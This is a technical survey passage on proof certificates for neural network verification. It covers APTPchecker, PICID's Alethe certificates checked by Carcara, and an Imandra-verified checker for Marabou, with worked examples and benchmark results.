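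These evaluations must also have guaranteed error limits. According to LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCert*, its checker only repeats the calculation for functions of this kind and doesn't prove that the mathematical library is accurate. George and colleagues offer an optional connection to Arb/FLINT, a library that returns a range certain to contain the true value. This solves the accuracy problem if the user is willing to trust Arb/FLINT.

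Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Attention, the main operation in transformers, calculates scores by multiplying pairs of values that both depend on the input, then uses the softmax weights to average a third set of values. A certificate can treat each step separately. Exponentials and reciprocals of positive numbers are convex, so a tangent line bounds them from below, and the line joining their values at the two ends of the input interval bounds them from above over that interval.

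Products need a different rule. If p ≥ l and q ≥ m, then (p − l)(q − m) ≥ 0, which expands to pq ≥ mp + lq − lm. This bound is linear in p and q, and the checker needs only the two lower limits. Similar inequalities bound the product from above.

The resulting certificate could be much looser than one for a ReLU network of similar size, because errors accumulate over many steps and treating the softmax weights separately ignores that they add up to 1. Splits also help less, because they tighten the relaxation of a sigmoid or a product but never make it exact. Troxell and colleagues avoid relaxations in their proofs for attention networks by bounding how much a small change in the input can change the attention output. A checker would need an additional rule to accept that kind of argument.

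### What the rational-certificate papers contain

In December 2025, Gokavarapu proposed a complete certificate system based on fractions in two papers, neither of which reports an experiment. The first paper defines certificates for bounds and for contradictions, gives pseudocode for checking both, and proves the checks sound. It also proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers.

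Nobody seems to have run the checker on the paper's examples. After proving f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1/2, Gokavarapu argues that f₁ + f₂ ≥ 7/12 is impossible by adding it to the four constraints above. The printed multipliers are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). They leave −x₁/4 − x₂/4 uncancelled, so the paper's own checking procedure would reject them. They also omit the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, without which f₁ and f₂ could be arbitrarily large. The multipliers (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1, 1) give the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12, which proves the claim. Another example in the paper also proves it correctly.

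The paper says that a numerical solution "can be rationalized and verified" but doesn't give a procedure, which is the main practical difficulty in connecting the system to an existing verifier. The examples have at most two neurons, so they don't show how large the fractions would become in a real network. The paper also leaves smooth functions such as the sigmoid to future work.

The second paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes a verifier that would produce these certificates. It would use relaxations first, treat selected neurons exactly if the relaxations were inconclusive, and then split the problem. The time to check each certificate grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The paper states that no software accompanies it, and its benchmarks section recommends measurements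 for a future evaluation.

Anyone implementing the paper's method would need to correct two details. The main algorithm, as printed, returns "unknown" even after it has ruled out every region, so it never returns UNSAT. The second detail is in the rule for merging bounds, which says that if y ≤ t₁ in one half of a region and y ≤ t₂ in the other, then y is at most the larger of the two in the whole region. The paper says the verifier can reuse this result globally, but it holds only in the region that was split. In the paper's example, y is at most 0 when x is between 0 and 1/2, but reaches 1 when x is 1. Merging two bounds from that range and using the result at x = 1 would be unsound. Elsewhere the paper requires global proofs for globally reused bounds, so a checker should enforce that requirement.

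### Certificate export in 2026

The available working software is closer to α,β-CROWN, but it covers only part of the proof. The 2026 competition rules specify a file format for counterexamples but none for evidence that a property holds. The α,β-CROWN team's description of its entry doesn't mention certificates. LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates* explains how to export results from a related program for training neural controllers. The user runs the external verifier with certificate export turned on, saves a file, and passes it to TorchLean.

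According to LeanDojo's *AbCrown Leaf Certificate*, TorchLean checks that each leaf's input box lies inside the original box and that each leaf contains a lower bound above the threshold for unsafe behavior. It doesn't recompute the bound. For the two-neuron network, a file containing only the leaf 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, with a claimed lower bound of 5 on y, would pass both checks if the threshold were below 5, even though the bound is false and no leaf covers negative x. The documentation recommends the format for testing software that reads and writes these files and for reviewing certificate workflows. A certificate in this format isn't yet independent evidence for an UNSAT verdict.

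TorchLean can recompute bounds in its other modes, but these are weaker than the external verifier's. George and colleagues compared the two on 30 robustness queries for handwritten-digit classifiers. Plain intervals proved none. TorchLean's own CROWN bounds proved 6, and adding adjustable slopes didn't increase the number. An external α-CROWN program proved 13, but those results count as checked only if TorchLean can replay the exported bounds. TorchLean checked its own 6 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so even these results depend on the assumption that rounding didn't affect the verdict.

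## Recording only the case splits and solving the leaves again

α,β-CROWN's results are hard to certify partly because it refutes leaves in several ways, including bound propagation, cutting planes and mixed-integer programming, and each would need its own kind of record. Duong and colleagues avoid this problem by not recording how the verifier refuted a leaf. Their certificates, called activation pattern tree proofs (APTP), list only which neurons the verifier had fixed as active or inactive at each leaf. Their checker, APTPchecker, then refutes every leaf again with a mixed-integer solver.

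The format suits any verifier that searches by splitting on neurons, among which they count α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and Marabou. Such a verifier needs few changes because it already keeps a list of open subqueries. When it rules one out, it also writes that subquery's pattern of active and inactive neurons to the certificate.

### A certificate with four leaves

The example in the paper is a network with two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs. The property is that y₁ > y₂ whenever x₁ is between −2 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The verifier splits on neuron 4 and can immediately refute the inactive case. In the active case it splits on neuron 2, refutes the inactive case again, and splits the rest on neuron 1. The certificate lists four leaves:

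- neuron 4 inactive
- neuron 4 active, neuron 2 inactive
- neurons 4, 2 and 1 active
- neurons 4 and 2 active, neuron 1 inactive

Neuron 3 doesn't appear because the verifier never split on it.

The certificate resembles a VNN-LIB file. It declares the variables, gives the input ranges and the negated property, and joins the leaves with "or". The second leaf reads `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))`, where N_2 and N_4 are the inputs to the two neurons. The certificate omits the weights, since the checker can read them from the ONNX file. The checker receives the property separately, so it should ignore the copy in the certificate or check that the two match. Otherwise, a certificate with a narrower input range could pass for a proof of the full property.

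Before solving anything, the checker confirms that the leaves form a tree in which every split has both an active and an inactive branch. It can do this by merging leaves that differ in a single phase. The last two leaves merge into "neurons 4 and 2 active", which merges with the second leaf into "neuron 4 active". Merging that with the first leaf leaves a pattern with no conditions, so the leaves cover every case. If the verifier had left out the second leaf, the merging would have stopped early, and 4 of the 16 combinations of phases would have had no refutation.

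### Solving a leaf

The checker describes each neuron with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, and its output is f, the constraints are:

- f ≥ 0 and f ≥ z
- f ≤ a·u
- f ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 1, the last constraint becomes f ≤ z, so f = z and the neuron is active. With a = 0, the second constraint becomes f ≤ 0, so f = 0 and the neuron is inactive. A leaf fixes the phases of the neurons on its list, and the solver chooses the others. For the first leaf of the example, the checker adds 0.6f₁ + 0.9f₂ − 0.1 ≤ 0, which makes neuron 4 inactive. If the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, the leaf is refuted.

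These constraints describe the network exactly. If the solver finds a solution at a leaf, the solution's input values should violate the property, and the user can confirm this by running the network on them. A rejection by Marabou's checker is less informative, since it may only mean that rounding made a vector invalid.

A leaf reduces to a simple linear program only if every neuron's phase is known. Duong and colleagues rely on this reduction for every leaf when they argue that their checker is correct. But in the example, the phases of three neurons are still undecided at the first leaf, and the certificates in their evaluation left hundreds undecided on average. The solver then has to solve a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time.

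The limits l and u must also be correct. In the network of Desmartin and colleagues, a false limit of 0.4 on the second neuron's input would exclude the violating input (0, 1) here too. APTPchecker computes the limits itself, so this error could come from a mistake in its own bound calculation, but not from one in the verifier's preprocessing.

### Three ways to speed up the check

**Fixing stable neurons.** Some neurons have the same phase for every input in the region. The checker first looks for them with approximate bounds, then tries to show that the remaining neurons are stable by optimizing their lower or upper bounds. Each stable neuron becomes a linear equation, so the solver has one fewer phase to choose. The checker does this once for the whole tree. Duong and colleagues suggest repeating it for parts of the tree, where more neurons may be stable.

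**Pruning leaves.** After refuting a leaf, the checker tries to refute its parent, which has one fewer fixed phase. In the example, it might refute the third leaf and then try "neurons 4 and 2 active". If this also has no solution, the checker can skip the fourth leaf, because the parent covers both leaves. It then keeps moving up until it meets a stopping criterion. Each step up can save work, but the problem to solve usually gets harder.

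The leaves are also independent of each other, so the checker can solve many of them in **parallel**.

Fixing stable neurons increased the number of completed problems by 36%, pruning increased it by 5%, and doing both increased it by 46%. The combination probably does better because a parent is easier to refute once the checker has fixed most of its neurons.

### The evaluation

Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 16 image classifiers, eight convolutional and eight fully connected, with 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. For each network they sampled robustness properties until they had 25 UNSAT queries, giving 400 in total. A query counted as completed if verification, certificate production and checking all finished within 1,000 seconds.

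| | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks (200 problems) | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional networks (200 problems) | 177 | 1 |
| Total | 363 | 70 |

This comparison favors APTPchecker because it also counts the time each verifier needs. If Marabou can't solve a query within the limit, its checker has nothing to check. For their NeurIPS 2025 presentation, Duong and colleagues therefore also added APTP output to Marabou and compared the two checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The slides seem to have swapped the mean and median columns, since the mean can't be 4 seconds if half the checks took at least 204. If so, the median was 4 seconds for Marabou's checker and 3 for APTPchecker, and the means were 204 and 9 seconds. The slowest checks took 785 and 38 seconds.

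Surprisingly, solving the leaves again was faster than checking multipliers that Marabou had already found. The slides don't explain why, but one likely reason is that APTPchecker can prune a large tree to a few harder problems and solve several at once, while Marabou's checker has to process every leaf and every bound lemma in the certificate.

The format also worked with different search strategies. Two configurations of NeuralSAT and two of α,β-CROWN each verified between 337 and 400 of the problems, and the checker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of their certificates. The researchers don't mention any leaf that turned out to have a solution, so the checker probably ran out of time on the other certificates.

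The evaluation excludes ACAS Xu because its networks have so few inputs that verifiers can solve the queries without splitting on neurons. It also excludes residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, because the checker doesn't support them yet. All 400 queries were UNSAT, so the evaluation doesn't show how well the checker catches a false verdict. A few queries with planted violations would have tested that.

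### Recording less and recomputing more

The two verifiers produced certificates of different shapes:

| | Mean leaves | Median leaves | Mean undecided neurons | Median undecided neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT's trees are smaller, but their leaves are harder to solve. Before the optimizations, most trees in the evaluation had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but 17 had more, and the largest had more than 10,000. The checker failed on some of the small trees too, because the mixed-integer programs at their leaves were too hard to solve.

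These certificates are short. If a tree with 95 leaves were balanced, its certificate would list six or seven phases for each leaf, or 632 in total. That is close to the 605 numbers in a single Farkas vector for an ACAS Xu network.

The certificate is shortest when the verifier refutes the query before its first split, because the tree then has one leaf, with no phases listed. (The published grammar has no notation for such a leaf, but two leaves, one for each phase of any neuron, are almost as short.) This certificate is legal, but the checker has to solve the entire original query without help. If the check finishes, it is as strong as any other APTP check, but it may never finish.

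This can happen in practice. *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) reports that for networks with small fully connected ReLU layers, the tool's latest version gives the whole query to a mixed-integer solver before starting its own search. If that solver succeeds, there are no splits to record, and APTPchecker has to repeat the calculation. This is impractical for larger networks. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a mixed-integer solver at the root only for very small networks. On harder ones, it waits until no undecided neurons remain, because calling the solver earlier isn't worthwhile.

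One-leaf certificates do not contradict the result that UNSAT verdicts can need exponentially large proofs. That result concerns proofs that a checker can verify in polynomial time, and APTPchecker is not guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Isac and colleagues explain that a method for producing polynomial-size proofs of this kind for every UNSAT verdict would show that NP = coNP, which is a major open problem and may well be false.

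The producer of a certificate can therefore decide how much work to leave to the checker. Extra splits make the file longer but usually make each leaf easier to solve. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest search during development and, once every property holds, switching to one that produces easily checked certificates. This makes sense if many people will check the same claim, because the producer does the extra work only once.

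### 800 lines of Python and a commercial optimizer

APTPchecker is far smaller than the verifiers it checks, with about 600 lines of Python in its core and another 200 for optimizations. But it uses Gurobi for the hardest part of the checking, so the trusted base includes Gurobi, a large, closed-source commercial program that calculates in floating point. The trusted base also includes Python and the software that reads the network file.

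If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf has no solution, APTPchecker accepts a false certificate. Rounding errors can cause this by making the solver discard a region that contains a solution. Gurobi's numerical tolerances are less dangerous, because they relax the constraints and so tend to make the checker reject a true claim. Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding errors to make MIPVerify accept false claims. With a one-leaf certificate, APTPchecker does essentially the same calculation as MIPVerify, so it might accept false claims about these networks too. More splits don't necessarily prevent this, because every leaf still contains the same weights.

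Duong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the solver is correct. They argue that proof checkers commonly rely on a few outside tools, such as a theorem prover. But many theorem provers pass every proof through a small kernel so that users have little code to trust, and Gurobi has nothing comparable. Ordinary verifiers also assume that their solvers are correct. *FocusBranch* (2026), for example, proves that its verifier is sound if its mixed-integer solver is sound. An APTP check removes the need to trust α,β-CROWN's bound calculations and search, but it can't give more assurance than the solver does.

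The assumption is especially awkward for NeuralSAT, which also uses Gurobi, including to decide which neurons are stable. If a Gurobi bug causes a wrong verdict, the same bug could affect the check. Duong and colleagues propose using several solvers to guard against this. That would help with programming errors, because two companies are unlikely to make the same one. It would help less with rounding errors if all the solvers use floating point, because a network with extreme weights could make them all return wrong results.

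### What the CrossHair test covers

Duong and colleagues describe their checking algorithm as "proven correct", and the proof is a short written argument. They examined the code itself with CrossHair, a tool that runs Python functions on symbolic inputs and searches for a case that breaks a stated condition.

They first reduced the checker to about 100 lines, with no optimizations and a simple stand-in for Gurobi. The stand-in adds up the numbers that represent a leaf and treats the leaf as refuted if the sum isn't negative. They tested whether the program returns "certified" if and only if every leaf passes. CrossHair confirmed this on 58 execution paths before it reached its time limit, and its overall result was "unknown".

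Passing the test is some evidence that the main loop doesn't skip a leaf or ignore a failed one. The test can't reveal errors in the constraints for each neuron, the bound calculations, the file reading or the optimizations, because the reduced version omits or replaces them. The condition also doesn't require the leaves to cover every case, so an empty list satisfies it because no leaf fails. A checker that accepted an empty certificate would therefore pass this test, although it would accept any claim. The full algorithm has a separate step to prevent this, and that step deserves at least as much testing as the loop.

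### Certifying the leaves in turn

A producer could remove Gurobi from the trusted base by turning an APTP tree into a certificate with a proof at every leaf. Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, and at each step they solve a linear program in which the undecided variables a can take any value from 0 to 1. Refuting a leaf therefore produces a smaller tree with an infeasible linear program at each of its own leaves, and a Farkas vector can prove each one infeasible.

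A conversion tool could build this tree itself instead of extracting it from Gurobi, whose simplifications and cutting planes would be difficult to certify. At each leaf, the tool would solve the linear program, store the multipliers if the program has no solution, and otherwise split on another neuron. It would also have to prove the limits l and u, using the previous section's methods for intermediate bounds. A floating-point solver is fine because the final checker would test the multipliers in exact arithmetic.

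Many leaves might need no further splits. If the verifier refuted a leaf by ordinary bound propagation, the linear program with the same limits also has no solution, because its triangle relaxation is at least as tight. APTP doesn't record the verifier's limits, so the tool would have to compute limits at least as tight for each leaf. Where this fails, it could use a proof-producing SMT solver, as Isac and colleagues propose for repairing Marabou's rejected leaves.

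The expanded certificate would be much larger than the original tree. Isac and colleagues describe existing certificate formats as compromises between scalability, detail and trust in the checker, and APTP clearly favors scalability. A supplier could keep the short tree for routine use and expand it only for claims important enough to warrant it, such as one in an aircraft's safety case.

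## Writing the whole argument in a standard proof format

Marabou and NeuralSAT each write certificates in their own format, so only a checker written for that format can read them. PICID, a verifier built on Marabou, instead writes its certificates in Alethe, a proof format that general-purpose SMT solvers such as cvc5 already use. Carcara, an existing Alethe checker, checks them.

A neural network query is an ordinary SMT problem, so cvc5 could in principle solve it and write the whole proof. In practice it is far too slow, and it didn't solve a single ACAS Xu query within two hours in the developers' preliminary tests. PICID therefore keeps Marabou for the arithmetic and adds CaDiCaL to manage the search. CaDiCaL is a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula made of true-or-false variables can be true.

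### Dividing the work between two solvers

CaDiCaL represents the phase of each ReLU neuron as a true-or-false variable. When the search needs a case split, PICID chooses which neuron to split on by combining Marabou's usual rule with one from SAT solving. Marabou then fixes that neuron's phase, tightens the bounds, and reports either the phases this forces on other neurons or a contradiction.

Marabou explains each report with a clause, a list of statements of which at least one must be true. For example, the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive" excludes the case where both are active. CaDiCaL combines clauses by resolution, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". If it derives the empty clause, which has no statements and so cannot be true, the query is UNSAT. CaDiCaL records these steps in LRAT, a proof format for SAT solvers, and PICID translates them directly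 into Alethe.

Resolution also handles the case splits. Marabou's own checker has to confirm that every split covers both phases. In Alethe, the two phases are a statement and its negation, so if the verifier skips one, the certificate lacks a clause needed to cancel the other, and the proof can't reach the empty clause.

Carcara reads the query in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. Each row of the tableau becomes an equation, and each bound becomes an inequality. A ReLU with input b and output f becomes "if b ≥ 0, then b = f; otherwise f ≤ 0". The query also contains the bound f ≥ 0, so f is 0 in the second case. Carcara therefore needs no code specific to neural networks.

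### A Farkas vector as an Alethe step

Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic, `la_generic`, uses the common form of the Farkas lemma, in which every constraint has its own multiplier. Marabou's vectors contain multipliers only for the equations, so PICID has to add multipliers for the bounds. It first computes the combined equation. It then adds the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient c, using multiplier c, and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient c, using multiplier −c. All the variables cancel, leaving the same negative constant that Marabou's checker would have computed.

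In the toy network, the vector (−1, 0, 0) refutes the case where the first neuron is inactive. It gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, so the translation needs x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and the assumption that the neuron is inactive, b₁ < 0. All three have multiplier 1. In Alethe, this takes two steps:

```
(step s1 (cl (not e1) (not l_x1) (not u_x2) (>= b1 0.0))
  :rule la_generic :args (-1.0 1.0 1.0 1.0))
(step s2 (cl (>= b1 0.0))
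  :rule resolution :premises (s1 e1 l_x1 u_x2))
```

Here `e1` is row 1 of the tableau, `l_x1` is the bound x₁ ≥ 2, and `u_x2` is the bound x₂ ≤ 1. To check the first step, Carcara supposes that every statement in the clause is false. Row 1 and the two bounds then hold, and b₁ is negative. Multiplying and adding gives

−1·(x₁ − x₂ − b₁) + (x₁ − 2) + (1 − x₂) + (−b₁) = −1.

The first term is 0, the next two are at least 0, and the last is positive, so the sum would be positive. Since it is −1, at least one statement in the clause must be true. The second step removes the three statements that contradict the query, which leaves b₁ ≥ 0, so the first neuron is active.

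The translation also works for slightly inaccurate vectors, such as (−2, 1, 0, −1.999, 0) from the earlier example. PICID cancels the leftover terms in b₁ and f₁ by adding the upper bound on b₁ and the lower bound on f₁, each with multiplier 0.001. Unlike the rest of PICID's Marabou component, this calculation uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic, because a rounding error here would invalidate the step.

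Proving **bound lemmas** takes several steps. In the toy network, row 1 gives b₁ ≥ 1, which PICID proves with `la_generic`. Since b₁ is at least 0, the definition of the ReLU gives b₁ = f₁, and another linear step gives f₁ ≥ 1. Marabou's own checker accepts this kind of inference because it matches a rule on a fixed list. With Alethe, Carcara can check it from the definition of the ReLU, so the list no longer has to be trusted.

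**Holes** mark the steps that PICID couldn't prove. Marabou tests each vector before PICID writes it to the certificate. If a vector fails this test, PICID still writes the clause but labels it with the rule `hole`. Carcara checks all the other steps and reports the certificate as "holey".

A holey certificate proves that the query is UNSAT if the clauses in its holes are true. Any violating input must therefore make at least one of those clauses false, so an exact solver only has to search the parts of the input space where one of them is false.

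### Learning clauses from refutations

Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that their proofs could support clause learning, which might make the verifier much faster. By 2024, Wu and colleagues had rewritten the way Marabou saves and restores its search state, partly to prepare for this. PICID now learns clauses by identifying which case splits a refutation used.

Suppose the search has made both neurons of the toy network active. In the format with auxiliary variables, a Farkas vector gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ − 2a₁ = 0, but the bounds x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1, a₁ ≥ 0 and b₂ ≥ 0 make the left-hand side at most −2. The first three bounds hold throughout the search, and only b₂ ≥ 0 comes from a case split, the one on the second neuron. PICID can therefore learn the clause "the second neuron is inactive" and doesn't have to try the second neuron's active phase again when the first neuron is inactive.

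A simpler method would negate every split made so far and learn "the first neuron is inactive or the second neuron is inactive". That clause excludes one of the four combinations of phases, while PICID's clause excludes two. Each split that PICID leaves out of a clause doubles the number of combinations the clause excludes.

If the refutation uses a bound from a lemma, PICID examines the vector that proved the lemma, and continues tracing back until only bounds from the query and case splits remain. It saves the clause for each lemma to avoid repeating this work. PICID also uses this analysis to leave out of the certificate any lemmas the refutation doesn't need.

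NeuralSAT and several other verifiers also learn clauses. According to PICID's developers, those verifiers either use the simpler method or solve subqueries again to find shorter clauses. PICID can take the clause from a vector it already needs for the certificate, which offsets some of the work of producing the certificate.

### Solving and checking times

The developers compared PICID with a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe certificates. They used four benchmarks from VNN-COMP:

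- ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons per network
- CERSYVE, with 64 to 198 neurons
- SAFENLP, which classifies sentences using 128 neurons
- MNIST_FC, which classifies handwritten digits using 512 or 1,024 neurons

The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes for the other two. Each cell below gives the result for Marabou, then PICID, then PICID on 16 cores. The times are averages over the UNSAT queries that every method solved.

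| Benchmark | UNSAT verdicts | Solving time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180 queries) | 82 / 95 / 110 | 522 / 226 / 128 | 395 / 114 / 288 |
| CERSYVE (20) | 7 / 8 / 10 | 174 / 64 / 30 | 103 / 27 / 27 |
| SAFENLP (1,080) | 202 / 246 / 263 | 94 / 19 / 9 | 62 / 10 / 15 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | 165 / 209 / 215 | 343 / 75 / 50 | 8 / 3 / 8 |

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on these queries without using extra cores. Its certificates were also about three to six times as fast to check. The results for SAT queries were mixed. On MNIST_FC, PICID found 25 violations on one core and Marabou found 36.

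Running PICID in parallel made it faster still, but usually made the certificates slower to check. PICID divides the query among several workers, each with its own copy of CaDiCaL, and joins their proofs at the end. The developers suspect that the workers prove similar things repeatedly because they can't share clauses. On ACAS Xu, the parallel version returned 15 more UNSAT verdicts, but only four more certificates passed the check. Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 others, even with 64 gigabytes of memory available.

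NeuralSAT solved more of the ACAS Xu queries than PICID, with 135 UNSAT verdicts, and took less than half as long as PICID's parallel version on the shared queries. But it produced no certificate for 55 of those verdicts, and its checker ran out of resources on another 22. That left 58 confirmed verdicts, compared with 94 for PICID on one core. Checking took an average of 731 seconds for NeuralSAT's certificates and 114 for PICID's. The comparison puts NeuralSAT's checker at a disadvantage, because its certificates record only splits on neurons and ACAS Xu queries often need no such splits. The developers couldn't generate NeuralSAT certificates for the other three benchmarks.

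### How many verdicts have a valid certificate

PICID's developers say that it produced valid proofs in more than 99% of cases. The counts for the single-core version show which cases this includes:

| Benchmark | UNSAT verdicts | Valid | Holey | Invalid | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SAFENLP | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
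| MNIST_FC | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 558 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 54 |

Carcara checked 504 certificates and found 500 valid (99.2%). Another 54 UNSAT verdicts have no certificate because Marabou's preprocessor settled those queries before the search began, so only 90% of all UNSAT verdicts have a valid certificate. The share is 88% (527 of 598) for the parallel version, since Carcara also failed to finish 12 checks.

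The 99.2% figure measures how often PICID's certificates are correct, but the 90% figure is more informative for a user who needs a certificate for every verdict.

The MNIST_FC figures also overstate the number of complete robustness claims. PICID doesn't support "or", so the developers split each property into nine queries. The 540 queries so represent only 60 properties, and the 201 valid certificates could fully cover at most 22 of them.

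### The wrong verdict on CERSYVE

Numerical errors caused most of the problems on CERSYVE, although its networks are small. Kaulen and colleagues list two to six inputs and about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for these networks, which are for certifying control systems. Of the ten certificates from the parallel version, only six were valid, two were holey and two were invalid.

On one query, Marabou returned SAT and PICID incorrectly returned UNSAT. PICID's developers suggest that numerical instability led it to rule out a part of the search space that contained a violation. Someone who saw only PICID's verdict would have concluded that the property held.

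The certificate for this verdict was holey, meaning that some steps were unproven. PICID had marked these steps as holes because Marabou's test rejected at least one of their vectors. Carcara accepted the rest of the proof, so the violation had to be in one of the parts of the search space that the holes described. This gave the developers a much smaller area to investigate.

On CERSYVE, the verdict behind the hole was false. This is stronger evidence for certificates than the 2022 test on ACAS Xu, where every rejected leaf turned out to be UNSAT. A certificate with holes should therefore count as unfinished until an exact solver has resolved every hole.

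The two invalid certificates are harder to interpret. Marabou's test had accepted the vectors, but Carcara rejected the proofs. One likely explanation is that Marabou tests vectors in floating point, while Carcara uses exact fractions. Both properties may still hold, but Marabou hadn't solved either query on its own, so the developers had no second verdict to compare with PICID's.

### Benefits and costs of a shared format

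Carcara's programmers built it for SMT solvers, so it is unlikely to share bugs with Marabou. Users can also check the same certificate with some theorem provers, which can replay Alethe proofs. If a second verifier adopted the format, a customer could check both verifiers' certificates with one program and directly compare the certificates' length and checking time.

The format also makes it easier to repair a certificate with an SMT solver. The query is already in SMT-LIB, and cvc5 can also produce proofs in Alethe, so its proof can fill a hole without translation. If cvc5 finds a solution instead, the user has a candidate counterexample to run on the network.

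The standard format also makes the certificates longer. A Farkas vector for an ACAS Xu network has 605 entries in Marabou's format. The same refutation in Alethe needs up to 1,515 multipliers, one for each of the 605 equations and 910 variables, although PICID leaves out any that are zero. Each multiplier also needs a statement in the clause. Translating the vectors and writing the files increased Marabou's average solving time on UNSAT queries by 18% to about 60%, depending on the benchmark.

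PICID also certifies only ReLU networks so far. Its developers plan to add other functions made of linear pieces, as well as certificates for Marabou's preprocessing. Sigmoids would be harder, because the queries use a logic limited to linear arithmetic, which can't express an exponential.

PICID doesn't use the relaxation-based bound propagation that makes verifiers such as α,β-CROWN fast. Alethe could express a proof that a relaxation contains its ReLU, with one linear step for the active case and one for the inactive case. The harder problem is the number of steps. A verifier may compute new relaxations for many neurons in each of thousands of subqueries, and the certificate would have to prove every relaxation the final argument uses.

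## Building a checker that is itself proven correct

Marabou's own checker, written in C++, could accept a false certificate because of a rounding error or a programming mistake. Using exact fractions prevents rounding errors. To rule out programming mistakes, somebody has to prove that the checker's code works correctly on every possible certificate.

Desmartin and colleagues built a proven checker for Marabou's certificates by rewriting the existing one in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover (a tool for writing proofs that a computer checks). Imandra programs use a subset of OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so the researchers could run the same functions they proved theorems about. For a C++ program, they would have needed a separate mathematical model, which might not have matched the code.

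Proving the checker correct took longer than writing it. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) described a working checker but had so far proved only some linear algebra facts that they expected to need. By 2024, Desmartin and colleagues had proved the correctness of the part that tests a leaf. The proof for the whole tree followed in 2025.

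### How the Imandra checker works

In the Imandra program, a certificate is a tree. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers, and every other node contains a split and exactly two subtrees, one for each branch. Imandra enforces this structure, so no certificate can leave out half of a split.

The parent node now stores the split once. In the 2023 version, each branch carried its own copy, and the checker had to compare them. If Marabou splits on the value of a variable x, the node contains x and a single number k, from which the checker derives both x ≤ k and x ≥ k. This format cannot express the incomplete pair x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 from the earlier example.

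The checking function takes the equations, the two lists of bounds, the ReLU constraints and a tree. At a leaf, it tests the multipliers. At a split, it takes three steps:

1. It confirms that a ReLU split refers to a ReLU constraint in the query.
2. It computes the bounds for each branch. For a neuron with input z, output f and auxiliary variable a, the inactive branch gets z ≤ 0 and f = 0, and the active branch gets z ≥ 0 and a = 0.
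3. It calls itself on both smaller trees with the new bounds.

The function accepts the certificate if every test succeeds. In step 2 it overwrites the old bounds, even where they were tighter. Looser bounds exclude fewer values, so the function could reject a certificate that would otherwise pass, but overwriting can't make it accept a false one.

### The Farkas lemma as a sum of polynomials

Marabou supplies one multiplier per equation, and the C++ checker computes the largest value the combined equation can take. The proof in Imandra instead treats equations and bounds alike. Every equation has the form p = 0 and every bound has the form q ≥ 0, where p and q are linear polynomials. An upper bound u on a variable v becomes u − v ≥ 0, and a lower bound l becomes v − l ≥ 0.

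This is the common form of the Farkas lemma, in which the bounds also have multipliers and all the variables must cancel, leaving a negative number. The checker itself computes the multipliers for the bounds.

The original query of Desmartin and colleagues, which asks whether y can lie between 4 and 5, shows how this works. Suppose Marabou splits on the second neuron. In the inactive branch f₂ = 0, and the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) selects the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0. The checker adds the bound −f₂ ≥ 0 twice, and the bounds f₁ ≥ 0 and y − 4 ≥ 0 once each:

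(2f₂ − f₁ − y) + 2(−f₂) + f₁ + (y − 4) = −4.

If a solution existed, every equation would contribute 0 to the sum and every bound at least 0, so the sum couldn't be negative. The proof of this, including its supporting lemmas, takes nearly 200 lines of Imandra. The researchers proved only the direction of the Farkas lemma that a checker relies on.

For the active branch, the researchers' slides print the vector (0, 0, 1, −2, 0). The checker would reject this vector because it combines the third equation with the fourth, which describes the first neuron, and the resulting sum can be as large as 10. The intended vector was probably (0, 0, 1, 0, −2), which uses the fifth equation instead of the fourth. It gives −f₁ − y + 2z₂ + 2a₂, which is at most 0 − 4 + 2 + 0 = −2.

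The checker stores the query as a table of coefficients and lists of bounds, not as polynomials, so the researchers also had to prove that a contradiction between the polynomials implies a contradiction in the original query. The two forms match one to one, but proving this was awkward because the code builds the bound polynomials by list position and checks the bounds by working through the list from the front.

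### Covering every case

The soundness proof also needs a lemma about splits, which states that any solution to the query at a node solves the query in at least one of its branches. For a split on a ReLU neuron, if z is negative, then f = 0 and the solution fits the inactive branch. Otherwise f = z, so a = 0 and the solution fits the active branch. For a split on one variable, the variable's value is at most k or at least k, so the solution fits at least one branch.

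This is obvious to a person, but Imandra needs a proof for each entry in the lists of bounds. The entries for z, f and a must have changed correctly, all the others must have stayed the same, and the three positions must be distinct.

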